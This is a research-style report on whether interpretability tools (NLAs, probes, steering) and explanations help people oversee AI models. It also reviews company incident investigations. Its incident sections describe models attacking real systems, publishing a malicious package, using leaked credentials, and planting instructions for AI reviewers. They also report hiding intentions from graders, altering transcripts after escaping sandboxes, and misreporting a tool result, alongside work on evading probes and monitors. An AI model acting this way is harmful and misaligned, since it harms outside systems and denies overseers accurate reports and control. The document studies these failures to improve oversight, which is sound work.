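The NLA measure flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from real use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never stated that it was aware of being tested. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for Claude Code could be from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from real use.

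They next steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested. The steering vector was the difference between the model's activations on a prompt announcing a test and on a matched control prompt. The NLA measure rose and fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried, including two knowledge tests in which the model stated no awareness. This evidence is weaker than it may seem because the steering vector encodes the idea of a test, so the NLA may have picked up the added vector even if the model's belief had not changed.

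The third change avoids this problem. The researchers had Claude rewrite the user's prompts in 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, an exam question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted to know which form they had. NLA-measured awareness was never higher on the rewritten prompts than on the originals, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

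These results are good evidence that the NLA detects something test-related that the model doesn't say. It is less clear that this is always a belief about being tested. One explanation counted as showing awareness was "Thinking through a complex GPQA-style question". GPQA is a well-known set of science questions, and a model could recognise that style while still thinking that a real user was asking the question.

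### Why the NLA figures are only relative

The percentage of flagged transcripts depends heavily on the decision to check 50 tokens. If each explanation independently had a probability $q$ of mentioning a test, the share of flagged transcripts would be

$$1 - (1-q)^{50}.$$

This is about 5% when $q$ is 0.1% and about 40% when $q$ is 1%. Checking 100 tokens would raise both figures even if the model stayed the same. A result of 20% therefore does not mean the model believed it was being tested 20% of the time, or that it estimated a 20% chance of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the figures only to compare evaluations or conditions.

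The measure can also be too low. In the blackmail evaluation, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Opus 4.6 stated its awareness of being tested more often than the NLA detected it. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and the stated suspicion took up a small part of each. If it covered 20 tokens out of 4,000, a random sample of 50 would include any of them about 22% of the time. Better sampling would not fully solve this, because the NLA's explanations did not mention the suspicion even for tokens right next to where it was stated. An overseer can't conclude from a low NLA figure that the model had no suspicions.

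### Other ways to detect it

Probe scores often don't match models' stated awareness either. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models and built a probe for each from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, the probes separated real conversations from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 70%. But the correlation between a prompt's probe score and how clearly the model stated its awareness never exceeded 0.19. For four of the six models, the strongest correlation was no higher than that for a random direction. The models may have recognised tests without saying so, or the probes may have detected the style of benchmark questions.

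To check such tools against a known answer, Donnelly and colleagues built a version of Qwen3.5-27B that adds the symbol § to its answer when it recognises an evaluation, but rarely says in words that it has recognised one. They then tested whether methods including probes, activation oracles and the Jacobian lens could predict the symbol from activations recorded before it appeared. The Jacobian lens resembles the logit lens but accounts for the average effect of the later layers.

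| Method, best version | Median AUROC |
|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | 72% |
| Linear probe | 66% |
| Activation oracle | 63% |

None of these methods was reliable, and the figures probably overstate their performance because each is the best result from at least ten versions. On one of the four datasets, all three methods were close to chance. A probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, like those of Heidari and colleagues, had a median of 49%.

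The § sign is also an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7% of responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions, but in only 5.0% of responses to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It mostly tracked familiar exam formats rather than suspicion about why someone was asking, and that suspicion matters more in safety tests. Donnelly and colleagues did not test an NLA.

### Asking what a model would do if it thought the situation was real

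An overseer who finds signs that a model is aware of being tested still needs to know whether its good behaviour depends on that awareness. Hua and colleagues (2025) proposed steering the model towards believing that it is in real use. The overseer runs the same scenario with and without steering. If misconduct is more common with steering, the model may have been behaving well because it recognised the test. The steering vector comes from the same 16 pairs of prompts as Heidari and colleagues' probes. Donnelly and colleagues report that Hua's team checked the method on a model trained to add a certain kind of note to its code only during evaluations. Steering towards real use made the notes less common.

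However, steering may not remove the awareness. When Donnelly and colleagues steered their own model towards real use, the frequency of the § sign fell from 5.0% to 0.2% on HarmBench, but only from 99.7% to 90.6% on MMLU. A steered model that behaves well may therefore still be aware that it is being tested. Stating in the prompt that the interaction was not an evaluation worked much better, reducing the frequency to below 1% on every dataset. But a more suspicious model might treat such a statement as evidence of a test.

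Steering may also change behaviour for other reasons. Heidari and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave empty responses at some steering strengths. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a subtler case. Qwen3-30B-Thinking scored 33.2% for self-preservation without steering, 22.4% when steered against awareness of being tested, and 27.0% when steered towards it. If awareness had been hiding a tendency towards self-preservation, suppressing awareness should have raised the score. Since steering in either direction lowered it, and the model's scores varied a lot anyway, the result provides little evidence about awareness. An overseer who had tried only one direction would not have known this. Steering with random vectors of the same size is another useful check.

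Even a successful intervention produces a slightly different model. One argument in the replies to the forum thread *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* was that interventions degrade a frontier model, so the results no longer describe the original. A commenter responded that they expected misalignment rates to change smoothly with intelligence, in which case a slightly weaker model would still be informative. This is less reassuring for misconduct that takes skill, since a weakened model might behave well only because it could no longer carry out a complicated plan.

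A model's belief about what a test is for may also matter. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was measuring. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose or an incorrect one shifted its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. Steering against the general idea of a test may leave these beliefs in place. An overseer who assumed that awareness always makes a model look safer would also have adjusted these scores in the wrong direction.

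## Experiments on whether explanations help people judge AI

An explanation helps an overseer if the overseer judges more accurately with it than without it. To measure this, researchers randomly choose which people receive the explanation, then compare the accuracy of those who did with that of those who didn't. An explanation can be true, clear and convincing without improving accuracy. AI systems acting as auditors often missed a planted flaw even when their tools' output pointed to it, and people may do the same.

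### What an explanation could add

A small gain can mean that people used an explanation badly or that there was little to gain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, separate the two by comparing people with an ideal reasoner. They define three quantities:

$$\underbrace{R_X - R_0}_{\text{total possible gain}} \qquad \underbrace{R_X - R_H}_{\text{gain still open to people}} \qquad \underbrace{B_1 - B_0}_{\text{actual gain}}$$

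$R_0$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who knows only how common each answer is. $R_X$ is the score of an ideal reasoner who sees the whole case, and $R_H$ is the score of one who sees only the verdicts that people reached unaided. $B_1$ is people's own score with the explanation, and $B_0$ is their score without it.

In an invented example, reviewers must accept or reject 100 patches from a coding agent, 60 of them sound and 40 faulty. Accepting every patch would give 60 correct verdicts. If the best possible use of the code and test results would give 90, reviewers could gain at most 30 more correct verdicts.

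| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound patches accepted | 50 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Faulty patches accepted | 18 of 40 | 22 of 40 |
| Correct verdicts | 72 | 76 |
| Share of accepted patches that are faulty | 26.5% | 27.5% |

Unaided reviewers score 72 and could gain up to 18 more points. The explanation raises their score by 4, but they also accept four more faulty patches. It makes them more likely to accept both sound and faulty patches, and accuracy rises because most patches are sound. If accepting a faulty patch carries five times the penalty of rejecting a sound one, the total penalty rises from 100 to 112. Guo and colleagues' scores can reflect this because the researcher sets the value of each outcome.

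They also prove that an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the input and the AI's prediction, because the explanation adds no information to them. Such explanations can help people only because people miss things that an ideal reasoner would not. (The Pando bound on what an internal tool can add also assumes an ideal predictor.) The proof does not cover an overseer who is unsure which of two models produced an output, because activations could then give even an ideal reasoner new information.

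### Hotel reviews and product reviews

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people classified text with an AI's help. They report confidence intervals but not the number of participants.

Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Some saw two similar reviews as examples, some saw a heatmap highlighting the words that mattered most to the AI's prediction, and some saw a fake heatmap that highlighted words at random. Bansal and colleagues (2021) asked people to judge whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The explanations they saw supported the AI's most likely answer, supported both answers, switched between these two approaches, or came from human experts.

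| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar examples | +8 (4 to 11) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive or negative, books | All four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive or negative, beer | All four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People are poor at spotting deceptive reviews, and without help they achieved only about a fifth of the total possible gain. Guo and colleagues estimate that good use of the examples could have improved accuracy by roughly 10%, and good use of the heatmaps by roughly 15%, so people achieved much of the available improvement.

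For the product reviews, the explanations contained almost nothing that people had not already worked out. For book reviews, an explanation of the AI's most likely answer could by itself provide about half of the total possible gain, but most of its information overlapped with what readers could see in the review. Explaining both answers made people slightly worse at judging beer reviews. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the lack of benefit, and they recommend first testing people without explanations to find out what they miss.

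The random heatmap's highlighting had no meaning, yet it produced most of the real heatmap's gain. Any highlighting may have made people read more carefully or made the AI's prediction look better founded. Without this control, the whole 10-point gain would have seemed to come from the explanation's content.

Tasks that are too easy can also hide the benefit of an explanation. *ReTrace* (2025) tested two ways of displaying a model's written reasoning as a diagram. People judged 17 of 18 answers correctly from the plain text, 16 from one type of diagram and 17 from the other. Because they did so well with the plain text, the diagrams could hardly have improved their scores.

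### Combining human and AI raters

An overseer can also let an AI judge the easy cases and have people judge the rest. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from the Gemini chatbot's answers. Careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. The AI rater searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

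The AI was right 87.7% of the time. The 475 human participants were right 75.1% of the time individually and 80.6% of the time by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the human majority scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences that were hard for it. They compared an unaided group with nine groups that saw different parts of the AI's work, averaging 72 people per group. The table compares some of these groups' results on the 280 sentences with the unaided group's.

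| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results and quoted evidence | Better | No reliable change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Search results only | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Opposing arguments for each verdict | No reliable change | No reliable change |

Only search results with quoted evidence significantly improved overall accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped people most when the AI was right, raising their accuracy to 86%, but when it was wrong they did worse than unaided people, even though the display warned that the verdict could be incorrect. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People could assess the quotations from web pages for themselves, and these may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong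 conclusion from them.

In a further round, people with quoted evidence raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% in the first round. Practice may explain some of this improvement, because many raters had gained experience since then. In a later round, unaided individuals scored 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quoted evidence no longer improved accuracy, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence reduced it. If overseers test an explanation on newcomers, the results may therefore not hold for experienced staff.

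### Different kinds of AI error

Opposing arguments did better in an experiment on reporting illegal posts, where they protected people from the AI's mistakes. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) analysed results from 450 people in Germany, who each saw 12 invented social media posts, two of them illegal. Participants had to report the illegal posts and choose the provision of German law that each one broke. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several provisions. Each person with AI help received correct help on one illegal post and misleading help on the other.

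When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the right provision 74% of the time, against 46% for people who saw a single suggestion. They did better even though the researchers had given the wrong provision stronger support than its competitors. When the AI was right, people who saw a single suggestion chose correctly 86.7% of the time, against 82% for people who saw both sides, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw a single suggestion also decided faster, with a median time of 204 seconds against 236.

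If these rates held in real use, arguments on both sides would give more correct choices whenever the AI was wrong more than about 14% of the time:

$$0.74e + 0.82(1-e) > 0.46e + 0.867(1-e) \quad\Rightarrow\quad e > 0.144,$$

where $e$ is the AI's error rate. People might rely more heavily on an AI that was usually right, however, which would change the rates. The accuracy analysis also leaves out the unaided group, so it does not show how much either kind of help improved on none.

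The kind of error also mattered. Near misses, such as suggesting incitement to crime when the post was incitement to hatred, were the most harmful, so nearly correct explanations should concern overseers most. People were better at rejecting provisions that were too broad, and best at rejecting irrelevant ones. Arguments on both sides helped least with the irrelevant provisions, which people often rejected anyway.

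The improvement in participants' choices did not extend to the justifications they wrote. Two trained coders rated the justifications and found no reliable difference between the three groups. A reviewer who reaches the right verdict with an AI's help may still be unable to defend it.

### Trust without better judgement

Explanations can increase people's trust in an AI without making them better at spotting its mistakes. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

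$$\text{false trust} = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted}}{\text{all answers accepted}}.$$

People who saw the model's written reasoning accepted 64.5% of its answers, and 41.9% of those were wrong, so about 27 of every 100 judgements accepted a wrong answer. False trust was especially high when explanations presented only the case for an answer, and lowest when they presented the cases for and against it together.

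People can accept a wrong answer because they like the conclusion and do not examine the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), researchers planted errors in models' chains of thought. Participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict, and those who trusted the model more tended to find fewer errors. An overseer who read reasoning this way would offer little protection against an agent whose reasoning makes its misconduct sound justified.

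People also see answers in explanations that don't contain them. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed 316 people explanations of an AI's decisions about credit card limits. One kind ranked the factors behind a decision, and the other used curves to show how the AI's score would change if one factor varied. Some questions could not be answered from the explanation, and participants could say so. Without further help, they recognised only 28.7% of these questions when shown rankings and 16.4% when shown curves.

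In interviews with nine other people, Xuan and colleagues found that participants filled such gaps with assumptions. Several thought that a factor with a negative effect needed to increase, which does not follow. Seeing more explanations did not reliably correct them. One participant wrongly used the curves to rank the factors, then treated a similar ranking elsewhere as confirmation. An overseer could also fill gaps in internal evidence with assumptions, for example by taking an active feature named "unit tests" as proof that an agent wrote its patch only to pass the tests.

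A chatbot that told people what an explanation could not show raised their recognition of unanswerable questions to 49.7% for the rankings and 34.3% for the curves. When it also supplied an explanation that did answer the question, recognition reached 65.7% and 60.6%. The researchers tested participants after removing the chatbot, so participants had learned something about the explanations themselves.

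Studies of people overseeing agents have also found that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues designed an interface that set out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents on several tasks. They found defects much more often on some tasks than on others, but their confidence hardly changed. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but never made the one check that would have exposed a hidden defect. Explanations might help overseers most by showing them what to check.

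### Evidence from inside the model

None of these experiments gave people evidence from the internals of a frontier model. The heatmaps, rankings and curves came from older explanation methods, and most of the other explanations were text that a language model wrote or quoted. A search of papers published since mid-2025 found no experiment that measured whether human overseers given mechanistic evidence about an AI system judged it better than overseers without that evidence.

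The closest studies measured how well people understood features or their descriptions, not whether this helped them evaluate a model. For *Semantic Regexes* (2025), 24 experts read descriptions of 12 features from GPT-2, an early language model, and wrote phrases that did or did not fit them. *ConceptViz* (2025) asked 12 computer science students to try a tool for exploring sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, and assessed how well it helped them understand the features and how easy it was to use.

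Guo and colleagues measured judgements based on SAE features, but used a language model as the judge instead of people. They trained one small model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The judge, Qwen3-14B, had to decide which kind of model it was evaluating from a prompt, the model's continuation and up to five features with short descriptions. An ideal reasoner could get nearly all the useful information from the top three features, but Qwen gained only 2 percentage points from three features and 4 points from five. Qwen also wrote the descriptions, so they may have suited it better than they would suit a person.

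Human auditing games offer only indirect evidence. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had good probe evidence against Cedar but distrusted it, so people may give internal evidence too little weight. In the experiments with AI-written reasons, people mostly gave the reasons too much weight.

A direct trial would need to choose its participants carefully, because paid online participants may use a probe score differently from expert reviewers of safety claims. It should include cases where the tool is wrong, because average results can hide harm in those cases. It should also give some participants randomly chosen features, as Lai and Tan did with highlighted words, to check whether any gain comes from the information in the features.

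## How AI companies use internal evidence in assessments and incident investigations

AI companies already use internal evidence to assess their own models, although no trial has shown that it improves people's judgement. Most published examples come from Anthropic and appear in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models, and in incident investigations. These are case reports, in which staff had a question about one model, looked inside it and drew a conclusion. The conclusion is much more convincing when something other than the interpretability tool supports it, such as a flaw in the training data that anyone with access can see.

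### Cases from system cards

Anthropic investigated whether Claude Sonnet 4.5's good test results depended on the model recognising the tests. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the model 100 scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct. The model never misbehaved, but in over 80% of the scenarios it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers found directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion and steered the model away from them. The model then voiced suspicion less often. It misbehaved in 0% to 5% of scenarios under most settings, but in up to 8% or 9% with some directions.

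Steering along random directions had neither effect, so disturbing the model does not fully explain the change. The perfect score therefore depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. But even the worst steered result was slightly better than the previous model's rate of about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. Natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and this helped researchers find faulty training data that paired English prompts with replies in another language. The data are good independent evidence because a person can read them without trusting the NLA, and they also showed Anthropic what to fix. However, a simple search for replies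 in a different language from their prompts might have found the same examples.

In another case, Opus 4.6 received the result 492 from a tool but reported 491. The transcript showed the discrepancy but not the reason for it. Internal evidence suggested that the model had already worked out 491 and kept to that answer, which makes a copying error less likely. This evidence does not establish whether the model distrusted the tool or was willing to misreport its result. An overseer could check part of this explanation without internal evidence by asking the model the same question without the tool and seeing whether it answers 491. Karvonen and colleagues found with other puzzles of this kind that a capable model can often guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

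With Claude Mythos Preview, a more serious question was whether a model could plan to deceive a grader without writing the plan down. In one task, the model added a flag named "No_macro_used" to its work, which could have been an innocent note or an attempt to satisfy an automatic check. Its written reasoning did not mention a grader, but its activations suggested that it was considering how a grader would judge the work.

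IST's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a training episode in which the model considered how to disguise its actions from a grader but left this out of its written reasoning. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the system card, quotes a description of one activation as "generating a strategic response to cheat while maintaining plausible deniability". Features related to manipulation were active at the same time. The agreement between the description and the features is somewhat reassuring, but both tools read the same activations and rely on a language model or a person to put the result into words.

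Anthropic was fairly confident that the model was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means and had no hidden goal. Behavioural tests showed improvement. In one test of destructive actions, the final Mythos Preview failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6 and 25.0% for Opus 4.5. According to IST, Anthropic also introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of the model as an agent. It is unclear how much the internal evidence contributed to that decision.

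Unwritten reasoning has since become a larger concern. Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic needs monitors that read activations. The finding makes such monitors more desirable, but it is not evidence that they work.

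### Whether the models believed the internet was real

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic had said the models apparently attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. Its evidence was that Claude kept calling the internet a simulation in its chain of thought. In the September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

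In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of those systems leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. The model mostly wrote as if everything were simulated.

To see whether this mistake was reasonable, Anthropic showed the results of the model's commands to separate copies of Mythos 5, one result at a time. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged such signs in only about 1% of its actions. Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence, but it interpreted it differently while pursuing its task.

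Anthropic also replayed the incident from the point where the model was about to commit to its plan. When Anthropic added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which Mythos 5 said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. However, the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, much as before. It gave up its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it searched for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

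Mythos 5 seems to have continued partly because it had already started. It stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder of the task's scope was the last thing in the prompt, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. Its answers about harm also depended on who might read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note.

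These results show biased reasoning, but not whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own account. Anthropic looked for such doubts with an NLA and a template lens, or T-lens. The T-lens measures how closely a new activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large body of text. A high score for "perhaps" suggests uncertainty, even if the model does not write the word.

In sentences that called the environment simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" had raised scores at 11.6% of token positions. The rate in a matched control was 8.2%. If the control is a fair one, then about

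$$\frac{8.2}{11.6} \approx 71\%$$

of the raised positions would have occurred anyway, so a high score at any one position means little.

The NLA gave a more direct result. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%) the NLA explanations indicated that it was real. Anthropic counted only cases where the nearby text did not question the simulation, but it does not report how often the NLA produces such explanations when a model has no doubts about the simulation. In one example, the model described a page on the payment service Stripe as simulated, while the NLA explanation described it as real. The page was in fact real, so the explanation may have reflected what the model had seen instead of what it believed. Running the same NLA on an exercise where the internet really was simulated would be a useful control.

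Anthropic also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 said that its actions were harmless and its surroundings simulated. It found a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 (4%). To count as stable, the sign had to cover at least 10 tokens in at least three of five repeated explanations. One explanation described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that the model was writing an argument that the situation was simulated, so the explanation could simply describe that text.

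### Where internal evidence added less

A second incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. It spent around 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a replica. Separate copies of the model judged that 66% of its evidence pointed to a real system, while the model itself had read only 31% that way. It later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack. In replays from the same point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so the stop is weak evidence of good judgement.

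In the original transcript, the NLA showed a consistent sign of rationalisation at one point, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Anthropic found no other internal evidence that the model was hiding doubts. This is weak evidence that it hid no others, because the tools might miss a doubt, but it suggests that the tools do not show signs of concealment everywhere investigators look.

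Anthropic then asked the model whether it would continue if it knew for certain that the target was real. In 225 of 300 answers it said no, but in 210 of those it carried on with the task anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. The NLA showed stable signs of rationalisation in 10 of the 210. Anthropic found no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. This is a sensible comparison, but its value depends on the number of answers. If Anthropic compared only the 15 remaining answers to this question, the same underlying rate would produce no signs at all about half the time, since

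$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{210}\right)^{15} \approx 0.48.$$

In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 openly wrote that its target was a real website. It assumed the site belonged to the exercise because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. Replays supported this account. Adding a record that showed a long-established business barely changed the rate of action against the site (67%, compared with 69% without the record). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero. The important question was about permission, and an overseer could answer it without examining the model's internals.

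| Model | What it wrote about its target | What replays showed | What internal tools added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Signs of a real system changed its statements more than its actions | Weak signs of unspoken doubt |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until it recognised a company | It rarely stopped unless researchers wrote into its reasoning that the target was real | Signs of rationalisation, mainly at one point |
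| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Lack of permission mattered more than realism | No reported finding |

The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had not yet investigated as closely. Anthropic calls the internal evidence on Mythos 5 inconclusive on its own, but finds it notable that this evidence supports the same conclusion as the model's answers to questions. It still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because its researchers have the most experience interpreting them. However, such reasoning and answers had misled Anthropic in July, and the clearest correction came from replaying the incident and showing the same evidence to fresh copies of the model.

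The investigation also led Anthropic to reconsider how it had trained Mythos 5. It had made one version with early training tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible, and another without them. Anthropic released the second version, which employees found more usable. In a later experiment, researchers took a checkpoint from partway through training and continued training it with a wider set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where 1 is best, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the tasks out was a mistake. It based this conclusion on comparing differently trained models, not on their activations, and it did not find a single root cause.

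### The UK institute's incident

The same question about belief arose at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a stranger's project. In August, the institute was unsure to what extent the agent "believed it was in a fictional test scenario", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). In October, Anthropic and the institute each published an investigation of the incident.

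XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic considered this case about as serious as the PyPI incident. In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which was a point in its favour, but it continued after an outside developer warned that its code was malicious. Anthropic also examined eight other runs. In five of them, Mythos 5 expected an AI system to review its code and tried to plant instructions to influence the review.

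Lindsey lists both of Anthropic's incident investigations among the work its interpretability team has invested in. The institute relied instead on replays, questions and written reasoning, and Järviniemi and colleagues found much the same pattern of motivated reasoning as Anthropic did in the PyPI incident. The incidents differ, so the comparison is loose, but it seems investigators could have found the biased reasoning without internal tools. Those tools matter more for the remaining question of whether the model internally represented information that contradicted its written reasoning.

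### Monitors that read activations

Investigators can spend weeks combining methods, but a monitor has to judge each action as it happens or soon afterwards. Anthropic tested one of its offline monitors, a Claude model that reads transcripts, on the PyPI incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the chain of thought led it to treat the actions as having no real stakes. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%.

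Removing the chain of thought would not help in every case, though. The same monitor would have caught the internal research model only because that model wrote about the harm it had caused; its actions alone did not trigger the monitor. This supports using a monitor that reads activations, which might detect a doubt or an intention that appears in neither the model's writing nor its actions.

Some existing safeguards already appear to use this kind of evidence. Anthropic collected scores from probe classifiers that detect dangerous hacking, running them on the models' actions without the instructions. The probes flagged more than 40% of turns in each of the three main incidents. Anthropic had turned them off because they also flag many turns in legitimate exercises. Such a probe can stop hacking by any model, but an overseer cannot use it to determine whether a model believes its own excuses.

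Anthropic has also begun to base production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, and the weak results from the PyPI incident support that caution. A monitor that relied on NLA explanations contradicting the model's claims about a simulation would have had no signal in 81% of the actions where Mythos 5 made those claims. One signal early in a long run could still be enough to prompt a review, but the number of unnecessary reviews would depend on the false-alarm rate, which Anthropic has not given for this signal.

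A monitor may also stop working if a model learns to evade it. Henry cites work in which Bailey and colleagues reduced the share of cases a probe caught to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over the model's training, which a model in ordinary use would not usually have. But developers control training, so they could weaken their own monitors by accident.

Tests of a monitor should therefore cover the whole system. In an April 2026 correction to its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its adversarial testing had covered only one key component of the monitoring system. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced wider changes. These include monitors that stop a training or evaluation run when a model probes the limits of its sandbox (the closed environment it is supposed to work in), which they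 can do without establishing what the model believes.

### Three companies' strategies

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to explain fully how neural networks work, by breaking a model into understandable components and describing how those components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical aims are to detect misalignment that a model does not express and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

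A complete account has been difficult to produce, but translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic's investigations also keep raising questions that seem suited to interpretability, such as what a model was "thinking" when it acted and which part of its context influenced it. The Russian replies are a good example of what the team hopes to do, because an internal clue led to a cause that others could verify. The PyPI incident is harder because no training example or other record can confirm what Mythos 5 believed at a particular moment.

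Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, the team said it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. It measures progress on proxy tasks, smaller problems with results that researchers can check. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites a case where simple activation steering worked better than more complex methods. This approach allows a team to drop interpretability when another method works better.

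Henry quotes the team's view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", which involve large models, complicated environments and long chains of thought. Two team members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, later helped carry out the tests in which activation oracles often gave vague answers and rarely noticed missing information. Those tests fit the programme well because they checked a promising tool on tasks it had not been trained on.

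Nanda has also argued that interpretability should be one of several layers of defence. A tool that misses many problems can still be useful if it catches some that other methods miss. Suppose a text monitor misses 20% of serious incidents and an activation monitor misses 60%. If their misses are independent, both monitors miss 12% of incidents. But if the activation monitor catches only incidents that the text monitor already catches, both still miss 20%. Overseers therefore need to know how often an internal monitor catches incidents that the others miss, as well as its overall accuracy.

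OpenAI's published work, including its assessment of GPT-6 Astra, has relied more on behaviour and written reasoning. At the time of that assessment, OpenAI was still only investigating monitors that read activations.

OpenAI's response to its own incident shows the same emphasis. In July 2026, agents running a hacking benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said that its current chain-of-thought monitor, which was not running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Henry searched OpenAI's 51-page report and a 91-page report by the evaluation group METR, and found none of the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". Neither report seems to have relied on evidence from the models' internals, though a word search cannot prove that nobody examined them.

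Internal evidence might have been useful because the agents' transcripts were not entirely secure. The agents had researched how to edit or delete them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of those it evaluated. Investigators could have compared the transcripts with activations recorded during the incident. Activations recomputed afterwards from an altered transcript would only show how the model processes the altered text. In any case, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. A company that wants internal evidence after an incident has to keep either the activations or a working copy of the model.

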